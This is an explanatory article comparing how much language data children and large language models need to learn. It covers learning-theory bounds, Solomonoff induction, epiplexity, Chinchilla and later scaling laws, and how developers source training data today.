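# Does intelligence require large amounts of data? What training data and environment contribute to learned capabilities

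## What the question means and how large the gap is

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of what they can do from data rather than following rules written by programmers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, while children learn to talk from a few years of hearing the speech around them. Researchers compare learners by their *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data or interaction they need to reach a given level of skill. Children are far more sample-efficient than language models at learning language, and researchers have proposed several explanations but haven't settled on one.

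The explanation for the gap affects what we should expect of machines. If intelligence always requires enormous amounts of data, data will limit every AI project, whatever its methods. If only today's training methods require that much, a better method could remove the limit, perhaps quickly.

### The size of the gap

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, estimates that toddlers start to produce intelligible sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. He gave the estimate to MIT Technology Review for the August 2026 article "Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why", and Wilkins (2026) reported on the interview in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. For older children, a common reference point is 100 million words, roughly the number a 13-year-old has heard. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized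 amounts of text, therefore uses 100 million words for the larger of its two data sets. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire language from less than that.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its largest version learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, up from 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. A *token* is the unit of text a language model reads. It can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. If each token counts as a word, 15 trillion is 150,000 times the human figure of 100 million words. Converting the tokens to words first lowers the ratio to about 110,000, which is the same order of magnitude.

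Published ratios of a model's training data to a person's language exposure range from a thousand to a million. Most of that spread comes from which person and which model are compared, as the calculations in Frank (2023), *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, show. Frank took a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech a child hears, and 100,000 for homes with little talk. That gives a five-year-old between 6 and 60 million words. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for most of their youth might reach 400 million. He compared these totals with the 500 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 and the roughly one trillion used to train Chinchilla, a model from 2022.

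| Person | Words | Model or training set | Tokens or words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookish 20-year-old (Frank) | 400 million | GPT-3 | 500 billion | about 1,250 |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | A trillion-word training set | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 150,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears little talk (Frank) | 6 million | Chinchilla | 1 trillion | about 170,000 |
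| Toddler at the low estimate (Wilkins) | 10 million | Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 1.5 million |

Between the top and bottom rows, the change of person accounts for a factor of 40 and the change of model for a factor of 30. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives ranges of 10 to 100 million words for children and 1 to 10 trillion for models, so the ratio is between ten thousand and a million. Some of the variation is due to error. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* puts a trillion-word training set at 1,000 times the experience of a 13-year-old, but a trillion divided by the 100 million words of the competition's larger track is 10,000. In *Brains over Bots* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics says a human who learned at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that comes to about 1.1 trillion words, roughly the size of Chinchilla's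 training set. Llama 3.1's training set would take nearly a million years at the same pace.

Differences in units cause smaller discrepancies. A token averages three quarters of a word, but the ratio varies. In a later experiment, Frank used 24 million words of transcribed family conversation, which came to about 47 million tokens, or about half a word per token. Repetition also causes confusion. The models in that experiment went through the text 20 times, so they read 480 million words in total but had only 24 million words of data. The figures in this comparison don't count repeat readings.

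A larger uncertainty is what to count. Word counts leave out everything a child sees, touches and does, and they give words on a web page the same weight as words in a parent's remark about the dog in the room. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) therefore treats any comparison of human and machine tokens as accurate to an order of magnitude at best, which seems right. The tests also differ. Frank (2023) pointed out that researchers often test language models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expected a gap to remain under fairer testing, because human adults pass most of the models' tests after encountering far less language.

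### How a network learns from data

A neural network computes its output from its input through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. The result depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion of them. *Training* is the process that sets the parameters. When a network is trained from scratch, its parameters and output both start out random.

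A language model's training task is to predict the next token. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then compares this with the token that does follow and computes an error, usually called the *loss*:

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the correct token)

Suppose the text is "she put the kettle on the" and the next word is "stove". The loss is about 6.9 if the network gave "stove" a probability of one in a thousand, and about 0.7 if it gave one in two. For each parameter, the program calculates whether increasing or decreasing it slightly would have lowered the loss, then adjusts all of them a little in that direction. It then repeats this with more text.

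The steps have to be small, because a change large enough to make the network certain of "stove" would spoil its predictions about thousands of other sentences. Over many steps, the network learns whatever helps across many texts, such as spelling, grammar, facts and patterns of argument. This is one reason the method uses so much data. A single example changes the network only slightly, and the network may learn almost nothing usable from a fact that appears once in the training text.

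This first and largest stage is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text or other data. *Post-training* follows, using demonstrations of good answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Much of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. Llama 3.1 used 15.6 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. Post-training uses far less text, though Frank suspected that its interactive nature explains much of ChatGPT's success as a conversation partner.

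How much a learner gets out of each example depends heavily on its *prior*, meaning what it assumes before seeing the data. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who started out certain that the coin was either fair or two-headed, with both equally likely, now has odds of 1,024 to 1 that it is two-headed. Someone who started out thinking every degree of bias equally likely has learned much less from the same tosses, and cannot yet exclude a coin that lands heads four times in five. If the coin is in fact of that kind, a single tail will convince the person with the narrower prior that it is fair, and no number of further tosses will correct the mistake. Strong assumptions reduce the data a learner needs when they are true, but false ones can cause errors that more data won't correct, so a learner meant to cope with anything can safely make fewer of them.

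### Two meanings of intelligence

Whether intelligence requires much data also depends on what "intelligence" means. In one common usage, a system is intelligent to the extent that it is skilled at many tasks, such as translating, writing programs, proving theorems and planning a journey, however it acquired those skills. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). In Saldaña Ulloa's summary, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, relative to its priors and experience. By this measure, a system that performs brilliantly after a million worked examples may be less intelligent than one that performs passably after three.

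The two measures can rank the same pair of learners in opposite order. Llama 3.1 works in several languages, writes code and uses software tools, and it would outscore any five-year-old on a broad exam. But the five-year-old has learned from only a few million words. Frank gives the example of a child learning the rules of a new board game at school, which even children who hear little language at home can do. Josh Tenenbaum, who heads the Computational Cognitive Science Group at MIT, draws a similar contrast in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*. He says that some systems outdo biologists at protein folding, but "they don't know what a protein is". He thinks today's AI starts out very dumb and can become very smart, whereas humans are intelligent about simple things from the start.

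Chollet's measure is hard to apply because someone has to decide where the prior ends and experience begins. A large pretrained model given three examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt will often do the fourth correctly, with no change to its parameters, an ability called *in-context learning*. If pretraining counts as part of the prior, the model has learned the skill from three examples, about as efficiently as a person. If it counts as experience, the model also needed 15 trillion tokens. Children raise the same difficulty, since evolution shaped their brains before they heard a word, and there is no agreed way to convert genes into an equivalent number of tokens.

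Under Chollet's definition, the gap between humans and machines is a difference of degree, because efficiency is a quantity. Two learners whose efficiency differs by a factor of 100,000 are still on the same scale, and engineers can make machines more efficient. Saldaña Ulloa goes too far in taking the definition to imply a difference in kind.

### Three questions that people run together

"Does intelligence require large amounts of data?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

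**Must any learner take in a great deal of information, however well designed it is?** This is a question about what is possible in principle, which mathematics can help answer. People become fluent speakers and flexible reasoners on tens of millions of words, so trillions of words cannot be a general requirement. But this doesn't show that a learner can manage with little information overall, because children also learn through sight and touch and are born with brains shaped by evolution.

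The evidence so far suggests that current learning methods do need that much data, at least for general skill. In 2023 Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of text could manage incoherent autocompletion at best, without any in-context learning. In August 2026 he said much the same about GPT-2, a 2019 design, trained on 30 million words: "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". Results from an old design are weak evidence about newer ones, and BabyLM entrants have found better recipes for small data sets. A team led by Uri Hasson at Princeton has also had some success training models only on the recorded speech around eight children, one model per child. The models learned vocabularies of several thousand words, the Russian science writer Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, but recognising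 words is a much simpler skill than explaining a board game.

The best recent evidence that methods matter is that children's word learning speeds up with age, while language models' learning does not speed up with more data. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change using vocabulary checklists filled in repeatedly by the parents of 1,841 children. He fitted a model with an exponent, κ (kappa), for how steeply a child's word-learning ability rises with age. If every word heard counted equally throughout childhood, κ would be 1. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of child-directed speech, about what a child hears by age three,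 and found values around 1. Throughout, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error.

Over these early years children get better at learning from what they hear, and the networks in this experiment did not, so the gap is more than a fixed handicap. Why children improve is less clear. Older children have faster brains with more capacity, as well as more knowledge, and a curve fitted to age cannot separate maturation from learning to learn. Checklists of the words a child says also reflect how well the child can talk. If the improvement comes mostly from maturation, a machine might need a different design to match it, but if it comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, a better training method might be enough.

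**Must the information come from the outside world, within the learner's own lifetime?** A learner could instead inherit it, as animals inherit instincts. A machine can also start from a copy of another machine's parameters, which contain everything the other has learned. It could also get more from the data it already has by using more computation. One winning BabyLM entry in 2023 recombined the sentences of its small data set into new training examples, according to The Transmitter. In some domains, a system can also produce its own experience. A program that knows the rules of chess can play itself millions of times and use the rules to determine who won. It can therefore train on vast amounts of data without seeing a human game.

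This last distinction determines how a shortage of data would affect an AI project working alone. Outsiders can withhold text, sensor recordings and laboratory results from the project, but it can still generate experience on its own computers. Whether this experience leads to general capability, or only to mastery of games and other domains with clear rules, is a separate question.

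## What learning theory proves about the data a learner needs

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs before it can predict cases it hasn't seen. Its theorems apply to both brains and machines because they concern only what a learner takes in and what it predicts. They also quantify how much the learner's prior matters.

### Why every learner needs a prior

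*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds. There are four possibilities for the other two: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. The six kinds already tried are consistent with all four. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both remaining kinds in one case, wrong about both in another, and right about one of them in the other two cases. If the four cases are equally likely, the learner does no better on average than tossing a coin.

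David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) proved a general version, now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, given any two learning algorithms, each predicts unseen cases better than the other on equally many possible rules. This holds even if one is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method best predicts a held-back part of the data, and the other chooses whichever method predicts it worst. More data doesn't change the result. A learner that has tried all but two of a million kinds of bowl is no better able to predict the last two than before.

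Critics object to the averaging because it treats every possible rule as equally likely. The tastiness of each kind of bowl is then in effect a separate coin toss, so nothing can be learned from experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption, and they are right that it is far too strong to show that all algorithms are equally good. But a weaker result holds without it: any algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where a different algorithm succeeds. Without a prior, then, no amount of data supports a prediction about cases outside the data.

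How well a prior works depends on the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a learner's accuracy on unseen cases depends on how closely its weighting of the possible rules matches the rules that actually hold.

### How many examples are enough

The simplest kind of prior is a list of the rules the learner is willing to consider, which theorists call the hypothesis set, H. Suppose that the true rule is in H, that training examples and later test cases come at random from the same source, and that the learner picks any rule in H that fits all its examples. Then this many examples are enough:

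m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules in H, and ln is the natural logarithm. We accept an error rate of up to ε (epsilon) on new cases. The learner might draw an unlucky set of examples and end up with a rule that has a higher error rate, so we also accept a probability of up to δ (delta) that this happens.

Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* gives a short proof of the bound. A rule with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

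Now suppose the learner has to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones using 20 yes-or-no features, and we want at most 5% error with 95% confidence (ε = δ = 0.05). There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, distinct kinds of mushroom. How many examples the learner needs depends on which rules it considers:

| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Bits needed to pick one | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
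| "All of these must hold" | 3^20, about 3.5 billion | 32 | 500 |
| At least one of three such lists must hold | at most 3^60 | 95 | 1,400 |
| Every possible rule | 2^(2^20) | 1,048,576 | 14.5 million |

In an "all of these must hold" rule, each of the 20 features must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3^20 possible rules. A learner can find one that fits the examples by starting with every possible requirement and dropping each one that an edible example breaks. It needs only 500 examples, fewer than one in 2,000 of the possible kinds.

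If every rule is allowed, the bound is larger than the number of kinds of mushroom. The bound gives an amount of data that is sufficient but may be more than necessary. In this case, though, the learner does need an enormous amount. Suppose all kinds are equally common and a coin toss decides whether each is edible. The learner will guess half of the unseen kinds correctly, so to reach 5% error it must have seen 90% of all kinds. That takes about 2.4 million random draws, and by then the learner has memorised which kinds are edible without learning a general rule.

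The logarithm makes learning from limited data possible, because squaring the number of rules only doubles the ln|H| term. At this level of accuracy, each bit needed to specify a rule adds about 14 examples to the number required. A learner can therefore consider billions of rules with relatively few examples, provided it excludes almost all conceivable rules.

Excluding the true rule also raises the number of examples needed for a guarantee. H may then contain no rule that fits the examples, so the learner has to settle for one with few mistakes. Mohri's bound for this case depends on 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For the "all of these must hold" rules, the bound requires about 5,100 examples to guarantee that every rule's error on the examples is within five percentage points of its true error.

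For the middle row of the table, about 1,400 examples contain enough information, but finding a rule of this form that fits them is believed to be intractable as the number of features grows. A learner can avoid this by considering a larger set of rules for which a fast method exists, but the bound on the number of examples needed is higher for a larger set. So a learner with limited computing power may need more data than the problem requires. This could partly explain why today's systems use so much data, but the theorem is about simple logical rules and doesn't prove this.

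### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Could a learner consider every pattern and still learn quickly? In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described one that does. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating the data. It doesn't treat them equally, and gives each program a starting weight of

2^(−length of the program in bits)

In Solomonoff induction, a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. As data arrive, the learner discards the programs whose output doesn't match. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output a 1 next with the total weight of those that output a 0. Programs may also use random bits, which lets the method handle environments that involve chance.

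Solomonoff later proved a limit on its mistakes. As Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states it,

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, also called its Kolmogorov complexity. The error at each step is the difference between the probability the learner gives to the next bit and the true probability. For a 1,000-bit world, the squares of these errors add up to at most about 347, however long the learner goes on predicting.

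The bound follows from the starting weights. The true program of a 1,000-bit world starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000), so the learner assigns the observed data at least 2^(−1,000) times the probability that a perfect predictor would. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the perfect predictor's by at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. Its total squared error is at most half of that.

Each fifty-fifty guess adds ln 2 to the learner's loss, so in a 1,000-bit world with no randomness, the learner can be completely unsure about the next bit at most 1,000 times. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that this is the best we can expect, since each observation carries one bit and the learner must learn 1,000 bits. The learner needs little data because it tests every explanation against every observation and initially favours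 simpler ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on this ideal in his 2008 story "That Alien Message".

A learner can need far fewer observations when each one carries more than one bit. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one random-looking colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Describing the picture takes about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. But a sensible learner should expect the same picture again after seeing it once or a few times. To reflect this, they prove a tighter bound that depends on how much about the environment remains unknown given what the learner has already seen.

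These bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. A world can follow a simple pattern for a very long time and then depart from it. The bounds also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be large compared with 1,000 bits. Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs is a prior, so the no-free-lunch theorem still applies to it.

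Nobody can run this learner, because it would have to know what every program eventually outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes Leonid Levin's search procedure, which approaches the ideal answer only in the limit. Checking just the programs of exactly 1,000 bits would mean running about 10^301 of them.

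### Learning a prior from data

A neural network can acquire a prior through training. Suppose each training text comes from one of many sources, or tasks, and the network achieves the lowest possible average loss. Its prior probability for each task would then match how common that task was in training. As it reads, it would update these probabilities and use them to weight the predictions for each task. This is one explanation of in-context learning. A task that made up a millionth of the training data would take about 20 bits of evidence to recognise, since 2^20 is about a million.

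Real networks only come close to the lowest possible loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that if a network's expected loss is within η (eta) bits of the minimum, its error on a task that makes up a share w of the training data can rise by an amount proportional to η/w. With η = 0.01 and w = one in a million, η/w is 10,000, compared with the 20 bits of the ideal case. Averaged over tasks, weighted by their share of the training data, the increase is only of order η.

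The two results differ so much because a network can fail badly after an opening that almost never occurs in training while its average loss barely changes. This is a worst case, and networks may usually do much better, but it gives developers a reason to add data on rare subjects even when the average loss is already low. Li and Teng use this argument to support targeted sampling and synthetic (computer-generated) training data.

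### Facts and consequences

Some knowledge has to come from observation, whatever the learner's prior. For example, nothing about novels or publishing implies that Stephen King published *The Shining* in 1977. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which gives this example, follows earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in calling such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts follow from rules, so anyone who knows what a prime number is can work out that the 10,000th prime is 104,729 without having seen it written down.

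Language models make predictable errors on arbitrary facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a training set appear only once, roughly a fifth of birthday questions probably concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A model that answers anyway will get most of those questions wrong.

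Later computation cannot recover a fact that the data leave out. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of patients who report their pain on a ten-point scale. Two patients whose true pain levels are 0.41 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 both report a 5, and no analysis of the number 5 can tell them apart.

Many scientific questions fall between these cases. The boiling point of a new compound follows from known physics, but calculating it accurately may be harder than heating a sample. Researchers can replace observation with computation, or the reverse, depending on which is easier.

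### How computation can teach something new

The pain example illustrates the *data processing inequality*, a theorem in the theory of information that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. If X is some data about the world W, and Y is the result of processing X, then Y contains no more information about W than X did:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

A related theorem is that a calculation involving no chance can't increase the total amount of information. The rules of Go fit on a page, and by Shannon's measure, playing out their consequences adds no information. Random moves during practice do add information, but only about the random numbers. This makes it puzzling that human players improve through practice, and that AlphaGo Zero, starting from the rules alone, became stronger than any human.

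Shannon's measure of information ignores how much computation it takes to work out what follows from the data. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the rules of Go would also know the best move in every position, so playing games would teach it nothing. A person or a real machine can know the rules without knowing their consequences, and so can still learn from playing.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account. The paper considers all the programs that could predict a data set within a fixed time limit, and picks the one for which the program's length plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions is smallest. That program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The number of correction bits is the *time-bounded entropy*,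 the amount of information that looks random to such a learner.

Computation can increase both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. A good random number generator turns a short seed into a long string that looks random to anyone without the seed. The string has high time-bounded entropy, but its epiplexity is close to zero because a learner could not find any pattern in it in a reasonable time.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks on cellular automata to see when computation also creates structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, they quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30 they made no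 progress, because the results were effectively random to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

Limited computing power can even force a learner to discover more structure. A network that can apply rule 54 step by step needs to learn only the rule, but one that can't has to learn about the larger patterns that appear, such as shapes that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. In another experiment, the estimated epiplexity rose with computing power, then fell abruptly once step-by-step simulation became the better strategy. Something similar may happen in Go, where players can't search every continuation and so learn about territory and which groups of stones are safe.

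The arrangement of data also affects what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games that gave either the moves or the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the networks trained with the position first ended up with a higher loss. But their estimated epiplexity was also higher, and after further training they judged which side was ahead better than the other networks did, though they were no better at chess puzzles.

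These results also suggest that counting bits of sensory data can overstate how much a learner can learn from it. In the small images that Finzi and colleagues measured, over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Text had the highest epiplexity of the data they compared. A child receives far more bits through its eyes than from the words it hears, but most of those visual bits may teach it little.

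Epiplexity resolves the puzzle about Go in principle, but the evidence that computation can create large amounts of useful structure is still mostly experimental. Finzi and colleagues' existence theorem guarantees only a small amount of structure, which grows with the logarithm of the data's size, and it relies on an unproven cryptographic assumption. Epiplexity also counts all structure, including structure that doesn't help with other tasks.

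### What the theorems can't measure

To calculate from these results how many words a child or a language model needs, we would need to know the learner's prior and the complexity of what it has to learn. Nobody has measured either. We can show that a data set is simple by finding a short program that reproduces it, but proving that it is complex is much harder. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin which implies that, in a typical formal system, nobody can prove that any particular string needs a program longer than a few thousand bits.

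The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that predicts human writing as well as possible, which is unknown. If that program were one gigabyte long, or 8 billion bits, the total avoidable loss of Solomonoff's ideal learner would be at most 5.5 billion. Averaged over the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, that is less than 0.0004 per token, a negligible amount. But a 13-year-old has heard only 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, which raises the average to about 41 per token. Random guessing would lose less than that, so the bound guarantees nothing for that amount of data.

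The program would have to be shorter than about 2.4 megabytes to guarantee an average avoidable loss of 0.1 per token on the number of words a teenager has encountered. The genome and a child's experience outside language might leave that little to learn from words. The theorems don't rule this out for a machine either, but they don't show how to build one that could do it with a realistic amount of computation.

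## How capability has grown with data in large language models

Developers can't work out from theory how much text a language model needs, so they find out by experiment. They train many small models on different amounts of text, fit a curve called a *scaling law* to the results, and use it to plan larger models. The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, and people still use it to argue about whether larger models could learn from less data.

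### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. This formula describes their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected them in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

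| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| As corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

To check the formula, Besiroglu and colleagues worked out the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these losses badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. Their fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as they later confirmed.

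Returns diminish steeply with either set of constants. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text with the published constants and 6.7 times as much with the corrected ones. Each doubling of the text removes about a fifth of the data term, which matches what Frank found in his much smaller models trained on child-directed speech.

The study changed how developers divided computation between model size and training text. Developers with ten times as much computation had been advised to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.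 Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

### How much data an infinitely large model could save

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers whether children can learn from so little language simply because their brains are so large. He compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with the roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Larger models do learn more from each token, and the scaling law lets us calculate how large this effect could be.

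Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product of N and D. A model that is 1% larger then has to learn from about 1% less text. The extra size lowers the size term by about α%, and the missing text raises the data term by about β%. At the best division of the budget, the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term 1 + β/α times as large. Since the data term is proportional to D^(−β), the model needs less data by a factor of

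(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model would need about 2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The reduction is a factor of 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, while Patel puts it at about 10. With either set of constants, the model would still need 13,000 to 16,000 times the roughly 133 million tokens that a 13-year-old has heard.

The saving is larger for models that are small relative to the amount of text they learn from. The corrected constants put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 39, which raises its possible saving to a factor of about 11. For a model with 100 times the best ratio, the factor is about 160, which would reduce 15 trillion tokens to about 90 billion. That is still 700 times the child's total, but the gap is much smaller than Patel's argument implies. Developers of such models deliberately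 use extra text to keep the model small, so their training sets contain more text than the models' performance requires.

Matching a large model's loss also requires more than we expect of a child. A 13-year-old can hold a conversation and learn a board game without being able to predict the next word of a Portuguese patent application. The calculation shows how much text a larger network would need to predict the web equally well, but not how much is needed for a child's abilities.

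### How far to trust the formula

The power laws in the formula come from fitting data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the combined formula has no theoretical basis and that standard machine-learning methods fit the results better. The calculation above also goes far beyond the measured range. Fifteen trillion tokens is 30 times the largest amount that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and their smallest amount was nearly 40 times a child's 133 million. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the difference in computation grew.

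Another weakness is that the formula treats size and data as independent, so extra text lowers the loss equally for a small model and a large one. Researchers at Meta found that this is wrong. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, analysed two large sets of training runs and found that increasing both together helps more than the old formula predicts. They proposed

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

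When k = 1, the new formula is the same as the old one. The main fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula's errors were much smaller at the extremes. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that model size and data interact.

The derivation above also works for the new formula, because k applies to the sum of the two terms. The table shows what each fit implies for a model with the best balance of size and data, starting from 15 trillion tokens.

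| Fit | Data saved by infinite size | Tokens still needed | Multiple of a 13-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 8.5 times | 1.8 trillion | 13,000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1 times | 2.1 trillion | 16,000 |
| Videau and colleagues, public set of runs | 7.7 times | 1.9 trillion | 15,000 |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's own runs | 2.7 times | 5.6 trillion | 42,000 |

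If anything, correcting the independence assumption weakens the idea that size can replace data, because a larger model gains more from extra text and so loses more when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, when they trained models repeatedly on small data sets. The larger the model, the more it lost by having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million.

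In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, about as much text as a person encounters. With standard methods, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size because it fitted peculiarities of the small training set. When the team penalised large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual, larger models did better again. They also averaged the predictions of several models, and estimate that averaging infinitely many infinitely large models would match what the standard method achieves with 5.17 times as much data.

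These results make it very unlikely that size alone could close the gap. Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That seems right, but a scaling law describes one training method, and another could have different constants. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods with larger exponents.

### What developers train on now

Few developers still aim for the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model trained on more text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that leading models now exceed this ratio by up to 100 times.

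Training sets have grown by an average of 2.5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Patel estimates that leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion would now be at the low end. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Because the supply of text is growing too slowly, developers also reuse text and train on text generated by other models.

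AI developers also pay people to produce data. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit specialists to do sample tasks, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. Patel lists advertisements for lawyers to draft securities filings, consultants to write market research, and people to turn old documents into polished Word files. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Surge AI's revenue passed $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as simulated workplaces with tasks a program can mark.

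Patel says that in reinforcement learning, models make hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. One reason is that a pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to thousands of words.

The method also needs some successes to learn from. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it solves the task once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.1%. Expert demonstrations can raise the success rate enough for practice to become useful.

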